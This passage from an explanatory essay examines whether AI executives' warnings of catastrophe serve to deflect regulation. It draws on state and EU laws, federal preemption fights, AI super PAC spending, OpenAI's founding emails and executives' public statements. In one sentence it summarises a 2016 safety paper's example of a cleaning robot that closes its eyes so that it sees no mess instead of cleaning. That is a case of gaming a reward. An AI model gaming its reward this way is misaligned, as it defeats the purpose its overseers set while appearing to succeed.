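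The same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, starting in December 2026. Legislators therefore postponed one set of rules on present harms while adding another. They would have been less likely to add rules if talk of extinction had taken up all their attention.

### Discrimination and children's safety in the United States

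Colorado passed the first broad American state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It required developers of AI systems and businesses that use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care, among other things. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Technology trade associations and investors said it would be costly and discourage innovation. In August 2025 talks failed over how much liability developers should share with the businesses using their systems, and legislators postponed the law to the end of June 2026.

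In Colorado, as in Brussels, developers wanted their customers to bear more of the responsibility. That is sometimes reasonable, because an employer knows which jobs it is filling and whom it has rejected, while the developer may know neither. But the employer usually cannot inspect the model or its training data, so a law that held only the employer responsible would not address any bias the developer had built in. Most of the public opposition in Colorado came through associations, so it is hard to tell whether companies that warn of catastrophe pressed harder than the rest.

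The companies' positions are clearer on chatbots and children. In October 2025 Newsom signed California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. OpenAI welcomed the law. On the same day Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, for instance by encouraging self-harm. CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade association, had opposed AB 1064. Newsom said the bill was so broad that it might lead to a total ban on children's use of such products.

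In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had supported AB 1064, jointly proposed a California ballot measure on children's safety. Each had previously filed its own measure. OpenAI's support was partly defensive, because it faced lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for suicides, and the compromise spared it a ballot fight with a popular children's charity. But a company trying to keep legislators focused on extinction would be unlikely to pay to draw millions of voters' attention to the present harms of its own product.

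Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for children and make chatbot companies check users' ages. The Chamber of Progress, one of the trade groups that later opposed the Illinois audit law, said it preferred balance to bans. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill that combined safety plans with measures to protect children, which suggests that a company can campaign on present harms and future catastrophe at once.

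### Deepfakes

OpenAI departed most clearly from the deflection pattern in August 2024. In the same month as his letter against SB 1047, Jason Kwon wrote to another California legislator, Buffy Wicks, to support AB 3211. That bill would have required companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video so that people could tell where they came from. Microsoft and Adobe also backed it, but it never reached a final vote.

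If OpenAI had been using warnings of catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms, we would expect Kwon's two letters to have supported SB 1047 and opposed the bill on image markers. The simplest explanation is that SB 1047 would have cost OpenAI more. The company was already adding such markers to its images, while SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits over its most important future products. Cost also seems to explain how OpenAI responded to catastrophic-risk laws.

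Meta was also willing to accept some rules on deepfakes. Along with Google, Snap and TikTok, it supported the federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Large platforms already had staff and software for removing such images, so the law cost them less than it would cost a new competitor. Their support therefore fits the charge of regulatory capture, but few people would want companies to oppose such a law to prove their good faith.

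Musk's companies have been more hostile to such rules. X, his social network, sued California in November 2024 over a law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge struck the law down the following August. X argued that the law would lead to censorship of political speech. In early 2026 xAI faced international criticism because people were using its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children.

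### What research on industry influence has found

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who described several ways AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Some experts worried about regulation that would overemphasise certain goals at the expense of others, which is close to the deflection charge.

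The companies' lobbying papers may not reveal their influence through agenda-setting. A chief executive's speech about extinction might persuade legislators not to write a law on hiring software at all, so lobbyists would have no need to oppose one. In the interviews, people close to the policy process took this possibility seriously. But the researchers asked for experts' opinions and did not measure what legislators did, so the interviews cannot show how often it happened.

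According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, the technology industry's annual spending on lobbying the EU institutions rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Meta, which has not relied on warnings of extinction, spent the most, at more than €10 million. These sums include lobbying on privacy, competition and advertising as well as AI, so they do not show how much any company spent on opposing the AI Act.

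### Do the companies that warn lobby harder?

The record suggests that AI executives do not warn of future catastrophe in order to avoid regulation today. Meta asked for a pause in the AI Act and refused to sign any part of the code of practice, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. OpenAI has resisted duties that are expensive to meet and supported cheap ones, and Meta likewise supported a cheap one, the Take It Down Act. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang has dismissed predictions of catastrophe, is less useful for comparison because it mainly sells chips. Few rules on chatbots or hiring software would affect it directly, and its best-known lobbying has been against export limits.

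A company's products predict its position on these rules better than its leader's statements about extinction do. Meta runs social networks and gives away many of its models, so it has more to lose from some of these rules than Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses. A fair test would compare companies with the same products and different beliefs, but there are too few AI companies for that.

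Even if companies that warn of catastrophe and companies that don't opposed rules on present harms equally, that would not completely clear the ones that warn, because Meta could benefit from Altman's warnings without giving any of its own. If talk of extinction made legislators less interested in addressing discrimination, every company that sells hiring software would gain. But that effect would not show that Altman or Amodei intended it.

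Musk comes closest to the pattern that critics describe. He supported SB 1047, and his AI company, xAI, accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks in the EU's code of practice but rejected those on copyright and transparency. X also challenged a deepfake law in court. However, he has openly attacked the rules he dislikes as censorship or overreach, which makes it less likely that he warns of catastrophe to draw attention away from them.

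## Is asking for one national law a way to avoid any law?

A company that asks for one national AI law may want a single strict standard, or it may want to get rid of state laws while Congress does nothing. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and lobbyists for other large companies backed a ten-year ban on most state AI rules. Either would have left the companies with fewer binding duties. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would also override state safety laws, but it would turn many of their requirements into federal ones.

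### What takes the place of the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also stop states from legislating on a subject at all. Some federal laws set a minimum and let states demand more, as the rules on medical privacy do. Others set a single standard that states may not change, as the rules on nutrition labels for packaged food do. Congress can also forbid state rules and put nothing in their place. It did this in 1978, when it deregulated the airlines and stopped states from controlling fares and routes.

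Suppose California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and Congress then passes a law that allows 30. If the federal law only sets a minimum standard, California's deadline stays at 15 days. If it overrides state rules, the deadline becomes 30 days. If Congress instead bans state rules without setting its own, the developer doesn't have to report the incident at all. A lobbyist could describe either of the last two outcomes as replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national policy.

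If Congress overrode only state laws on the safety of frontier models, Colorado could still regulate hiring software. But a ban on all state AI laws would remove rules on present harms along with those on catastrophe.

### Fifty sets of rules

AI companies sell the same models across the country and cannot easily make a separate version for each state. If California adopts a strict rule, companies may follow it everywhere, so Californian legislators end up setting rules for people who cannot vote for them. Companies also have to pay lawyers to track legislation in every state.

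But state laws can differ without conflicting. California gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Two laws conflict only when one requires what the other forbids, and states have so far mostly copied one another's frontier safety laws.

Supporters of preemption often say that a patchwork of state laws hurts small firms most. That is a fair argument about laws like Colorado's, which reached many businesses that merely use AI, but a poor one against the safety laws in California and New York. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) points out that both of those laws apply only to the largest AI companies.

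The national security argument is better. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. A state agency is unlikely to have classified intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, for example. This supports federal testing, but the federal government could test models while states kept requiring companies to publish safety plans.

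The main objection to preemption is that Congress has passed no AI safety law. Shortly before New York's congressional primary in June 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Washington had made little progress towards a national standard, which left the industry essentially unregulated at the federal level. Older federal laws on fraud and discrimination still apply to AI companies, but none requires a developer to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

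Companies also have more reason to support a federal law while state laws are in force. Suppose state laws cost a developer $80 million a year, and a federal law replacing them would cost $50 million. The federal law would save the developer $30 million a year. But if Congress first suspends the state laws for ten years, the developer pays nothing, and the same federal law would add $50 million a year. A company that cared only about its costs would then oppose the law it had supported. A moratorium on state laws would therefore weaken one of the main reasons companies have for wanting Congress to act.

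### What the companies asked for in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. It counted 781 AI bills that states had introduced so far that year, though most state bills never become law. It proposed that companies willing to share their knowledge and models with the federal government get relief from such bills, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. This would have replaced legal duties with cooperation that OpenAI could later withdraw, so the submission is some of the best evidence that the company was trying to avoid regulation.

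OpenAI's request for federal preemption is much weaker evidence that the company was using talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation. Its main justification was that the United States had to stay ahead of China. In its own submission, Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic did not, and asked the government to build up its ability to test models for dangers to national security.

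Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May that it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules, and he asked for one federal framework with a light touch. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, raised the idea of a ten-year "learning period" without state regulation. Altman was not sure what that meant, but thought a single federal approach sounded great. He also said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a model.

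Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, describes this as a reversal of Altman's 2023 testimony, and on licensing it is hard to see it as anything else. In 2023 he had asked for a licence, which is a form of government approval, for models more capable than those of the time. By 2025 OpenAI's models were far more capable, so by his earlier reasoning the licence was closer to being needed. He may have had an honest reason to change his mind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, which made delay look more dangerous for the United States. But in 2023 he had warned senators that regulation might let China get ahead, and had asked for the licence anyway.

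Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety standard. The ban would have protected companies from state rules on discrimination as well as rules on catastrophe.

In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times*, but OpenAI did not join him. Amodei called the ban too blunt because it would stop the states from acting while the country had no national policy. He wanted a federal transparency standard, which could then replace state laws.

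Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to save it by halving it to five years and exempting some child safety laws, but Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

A company trying to deflect regulation would probably support preempting state laws even with no federal rules to replace them, as lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and Meta were doing. But Google's Hassabis and senior people at Microsoft had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while Meta's leaders had not. Amodei, who warned more insistently than any of them, opposed preemption without federal rules. A company's view of extinction was therefore a poor guide to whether it wanted the ban on state laws.

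In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order. Janssen reports that it directed the Department of Justice to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and that Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later. A president cannot repeal a state law by himself, so the order could only threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill.

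OpenAI's blueprint would base federal law on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, an approach that Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls reverse federalism. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary by thezvi, a blogger who takes catastrophic risk seriously, reports that developers would have to assess and reduce severe risks, submit to independent audits, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would get no blanket protection from liability, although only a few months earlier OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that offered much of that protection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would enforce the rules. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety.

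The blogger thought this could be an acceptable bargain if the details were good. But the blueprint was vaguer about the federal duties than about preemption, so the state laws could end before the federal duties began. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties take effect. A company that wants one national law, rather than no law, would lose little by accepting that condition.

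Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act combined preemption with federal duties from the start. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

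A three-year suspension can become permanent. In 1998 Congress stopped states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Trahan and Obernolte's audits would at least give the public something in return while the suspension lasted.

In September senators were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models, and place a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. No state has passed a law that lets it block a model in this way, so a company that accepted preemption on those terms would face more regulation than before, including something close to the approval requirement that Altman had called disastrous.

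Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers at the time of *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, but by early December Congress had still not passed a national safety standard. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democratic gains in November could bring one but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Microsoft and Meta |
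|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the White House, March 2025 | Relief from state bills in return for voluntary cooperation | Federal testing, with no request for preemption | Google asked for preemption of state frontier rules |
| Ten-year moratorium, May to July 2025 | Wanted one light federal framework, did not oppose the ban | Opposed | Lobbyists for all three supported it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No known position | No known position | No known position |
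| Federal proposals, 2026 | Binding duties based on state laws, in return for preemption | Binding duties with independent evaluation | No known detailed proposal |

### Leading the Future

Investors and executives have also spent heavily to elect a Congress that would choose one national rule. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. When the group began in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that its backers were putting $100 million into a network that would support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Its arm for Democratic races is Think Big, and its arm for Republican races is American Mission.

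Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the super PAC $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June 2026, according to Inc. (2026), so almost all of its money came from these four people. Gizmodo (2026) found in federal records that the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, whose administration has tried to override state AI laws.

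Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, and its spokesperson told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". In 2025, however, the super PAC and its non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption when Congress had no safety standard ready to replace the state laws. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that both groups later became friendlier to state laws. Their endorsements came too late to affect whether the bills passed. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois audit law after the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor.

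The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Janssen explains that it accepts preemption only if the federal rules are strong enough to stand on their own. A condition close to this would stop companies from using a national law to avoid any law. Public First's head, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told Brown and colleagues that the network had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million.

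Anthropic gave its money to Public First's non-profit arm on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei personally gave another $1 million. The condition on Anthropic's gift limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

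### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat that the party was almost certain to win. Leading the Future had announced in November 2025, before Hochul signed his bill, that it would target him. It opposed the bill's original version and accepted the weaker one, but kept campaigning against him.

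Think Big spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission records found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, which leaves about $13.2 million from the Public First side, close to the often-quoted $13.1 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Before the vote, Leading the Future claimed that groups linked to Anthropic had spent $21 million through five super PACs, but that total includes organisations outside Public First. Gioino reports that outside groups of every kind spent more than $40 million, a record for a House primary that year.

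Some of Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has helped the government track immigrants. Bores said he had left because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own donors, co-founded Palantir. The super PAC evidently expected Democratic voters in Manhattan to care more about immigration than about a patchwork of state AI laws.

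Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Leading the Future failed if it wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of that seat, but the result may have helped if it wanted to frighten other legislators, who could see that the sponsor of a strict AI law had faced $8.1 million of hostile advertising and lost. But the side that spent more also lost, so the money may not have decided the race.

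Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores. He said he was responding to OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation, although OpenAI denies that Leading the Future acts for it. The attack on Bores thus brought his side money it might not otherwise have received. It also made him well enough known to start a non-profit, Who Decides, which had raised $10 million by September.

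### What the money bought in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to the tracker that Stan cites, which is run by the writer Molly White. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) combines this sum with about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs were the model for Leading the Future. She argues that such groups back many candidates who are sure to win, which gives the groups an impressive record and makes legislators afraid of them. In close races, most of the two industries' money went to candidates who lost.

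The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42 per cent of it on the fight over Bores. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest outlay in a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom Leading the Future or Public First backed in the closest races also lost.

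*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. This is much more than White's figure, but it counts gifts, including those to non-profits that do not disclose their donors, while White counted what super PACs spent on federal races. Leading the Future alone still had just over $20 million unspent when the elections ended.

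OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Meta spent about $24 million. Brockman and his wife gave one super PAC about 14 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024.

In 2025, Meta also set up super PACs for state races. By early 2026 it had put about $65 million of its own money into them, partly to elect legislators who would oppose strict AI laws. This spending fits an ordinary business motive and does not depend on warnings of catastrophe.

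### Does Brockman's money speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans' gifts were personal, and that "no outside political group" spoke for it. It added that it did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into the group's operations. By this account, Think Big's campaign against Bores was not OpenAI's.

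Transformer found reasons to doubt that the separation was so complete. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and people in AI policy believe he chose Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither organisation denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four funders of his work and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that no part of its network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader made all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement.

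Leamer's messages suggest that people inside the operation thought of the money as OpenAI's, but they do not prove that the company paid. He may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that favours tighter rules, accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating the super PAC. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that OpenAI's statement left out how much its political chief had helped at the start.

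Many of OpenAI's employees objected to the super PAC. They pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and some welcomed the June statement because they could show it to congressional staff. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten days after the statement appeared, Brockman told employees in an internal message that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff. But the second $25 million had been due by the end of March, so Brockman had already missed the deadline before the May meeting.

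OpenAI employees gave money to the other side too. Inc. reports that people who listed OpenAI as their employer donated about $220,000 to Bores, Scott Wiener and a third candidate. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. These sums are far smaller than Brockman's $25 million, but they show that not everyone at OpenAI wanted to defeat Bores.

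A company president's donation is better evidence than an engineer's of what the company's leaders want, because the president helps set its policy. It is weaker evidence than a donation from the company itself, such as Anthropic's $20 million, which management had to approve. Andreessen's money is even weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want. His firm has invested in OpenAI, but he has dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe for years, and another group that his firm backs opposed the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, which OpenAI endorsed. Two thirds of Leading the Future's money therefore came from people who had never warned of catastrophe and did not need such warnings to ask Congress to override the states.

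## Did the executives believe in the danger before they had something to sell?

Altman, Musk and Amodei were all concerned about advanced AI by 2016, before any of them had a chatbot or a frontier model to sell, so they can't have invented the worry to protect such a business from regulation. But emails from OpenAI's early years show its founders choosing their public message to attract staff, and sometimes letting the prospect of money influence their decisions.

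### Altman's posts of 2015

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine was more likely to wipe us out through indifference than hatred, because its goal required resources that people use, just as we wash our hands without wishing bacteria ill. He expected this to be far off, but considered it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger for that reason.

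In the second part, he called on all governments to regulate the development of such systems. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work on computers cut off from the internet and let outsiders review parts of their code. He thought the United States would need a new agency for this, and in 2023 he asked the Senate for one. He also doubted that "a little bit of regulation" would make American companies lose their lead. By 2025, when he opposed requiring government approval for new models, he had become far more worried about the burden of regulation.

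The posts make it harder to believe that Altman came up with his 2023 proposals in order to hold back OpenAI's rivals. But he also wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He wanted generous research funding for groups that followed the rules, and three months later he proposed starting such a group himself.

Altman already had some financial interest in AI when he warned about it in June 2015. He had recently invested in a company that he said was doing AI safety research. He told a conference that month that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, according to *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015).

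### The founders' emails

In 2024 Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would "aggressively support all regulation".

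Altman presumably did not expect the public to read this. But he was asking for help from a billionaire who was well known for fearing AI, so he had a reason to sound worried. The February post is better evidence of what he believed, because he wrote it three months before this request.

A month later Altman told Musk that he planned to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter calling for regulation. He would then explain that the work had made him think about "what sort of constraints the world needs". In fact he had already published his ideas on the subject. He was staging the announcement, but he already wanted the regulation.

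In a November 2015 email, he proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts refer to this rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending the lawsuit, so it had an interest in showing it. Still, proposing a rule that would restrict one's own company is stronger evidence of belief in the danger than giving a speech about it.

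The founders also knew that their mission would help them hire. Greg Brockman wrote that it was "mostly important that our messaging appeals to the research community", and Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. In early 2016 OpenAI was offering new staff a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. If he moved because of the mission, OpenAI would save up to $500,000 a year.

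The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted to announce OpenAI did not mention extinction. In them, the two men promised to benefit humanity, spread the technology widely and put no pressure on researchers to earn a return. If they had thought researchers would join out of fear, they would probably have opened with the danger.

The founders of OpenAI were more calculating about openness. In January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk to warn that giving away AI research could be very dangerous. The archive omits the sender's name, but a trial exhibit identifies him. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". So the founders were willing to promote a principle in public that they expected to abandon.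 The emails contain no similar admission about the danger, which the founders discussed in private much as they did in public. Hassabis's message is also early evidence of his own concern, though he was competing with OpenAI for staff and his advice would have made OpenAI less attractive to recruits.

Some of the founders' private fear was about who would control AI, rather than whether anyone could control it. During talks in September 2017 about a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", meaning one person's rule through artificial general intelligence (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message). This fear is more convenient for an AI developer than the fear that nobody could control AI, because it can be a reason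 to build the technology before somebody worse does.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return "drive our decisions". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself in his private journal, "What will take me to $1B?" (Atkins 2026, *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*). A person can want a billion dollars and also fear that AI will kill everyone, so the journal is much better evidence of ambition than of insincerity.

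### The 2026 trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, but it tested whether the founders believed in the danger only in passing, because the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, SecurityWeek reported. Musk testified that AI "could kill us all" and that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and owned a competing laboratory, so his testimony alone is weak evidence. But in 2016, when he had no jury to persuade, he had written to Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

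Altman testified that Musk's demand for control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". He recalled that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control after Musk's death, Musk suggested passing it to his children. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman also said he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start. He has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he holds an indirect one through Y Combinator. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers pointed out that Altman also has stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion. He therefore has less to gain from OpenAI's growth than most founders would, but he still has a financial interest in it.

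Former board members testified that they removed Altman as chief executive in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and candour. That is a good reason to rely more on what he wrote in 2015 than on what he says now. The jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune (2026)).

### Amodei before Anthropic

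Altman singled out Amodei when he thanked the people who had read drafts of his 2015 posts. In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described five ways a badly designed AI system could cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, was a co-author.

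The paper shows that Amodei was working seriously on safety about five years before Anthropic existed, but not that he expected extinction. He and his co-authors wrote that researchers could study accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios could make the discussion too speculative. He may have feared extinction and left it out to win over sceptical engineers, but the paper doesn't show whether he did.

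In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, the interviewer suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". He replied that the company had paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and that it had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. This is his own account, and the research probably helped Anthropic to hire people who cared about safety. But a company that wanted only a reputation for safety had easier ways to get it than delaying its first product.

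### Most technology chiefs played the danger down

In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely found that most of the technology industry's most powerful executives played down the risk of extinction. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had explicitly said that AI could cause it. If such warnings served the industry, we would expect more of these executives to have given them.

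Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". When an interviewer asked Tim Cook, then running Apple, about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, telling an interviewer that humanity might lose control of the technology.

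Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would "do the world harm". He evidently expected talk of catastrophe to bring regulation rather than prevent it. The meeting took place years before the current dispute and is some of the best evidence of how a technology executive privately judged the effect of such warnings.

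A critic can reply that the accusation was only ever about a few laboratories. Kayser-Bril, for instance, blamed executives such as Altman and Amodei, not Cook. Lovely's survey is weaker evidence against that narrower accusation. A young laboratory that needs investors may gain from making its work sound momentous, while Nvidia gains from reassuring its customers. One of Lovely's readers suggested that differences in business strategy might explain the disagreement. Microsoft could also profit from Altman's warnings through its investment in OpenAI, even while Nadella remained cheerful.

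But this reply makes the charge harder to prove. Meta and OpenAI both train their own large models and would both have to follow rules for them, yet Zuckerberg dismissed the danger and Altman warned of it. Meta gives models away, which may explain part of the difference. The executives' beliefs are the simpler explanation, especially since both men had taken a position before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

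By 2026 disagreement had become more visible inside the companies. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a letter that July asking for the means to slow AI down. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that employees of Microsoft and Amazon also signed. In September even Huang spoke of the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, though someone could believe AI has become that powerful without expecting a catastrophe.

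### What employees say, and what it costs them

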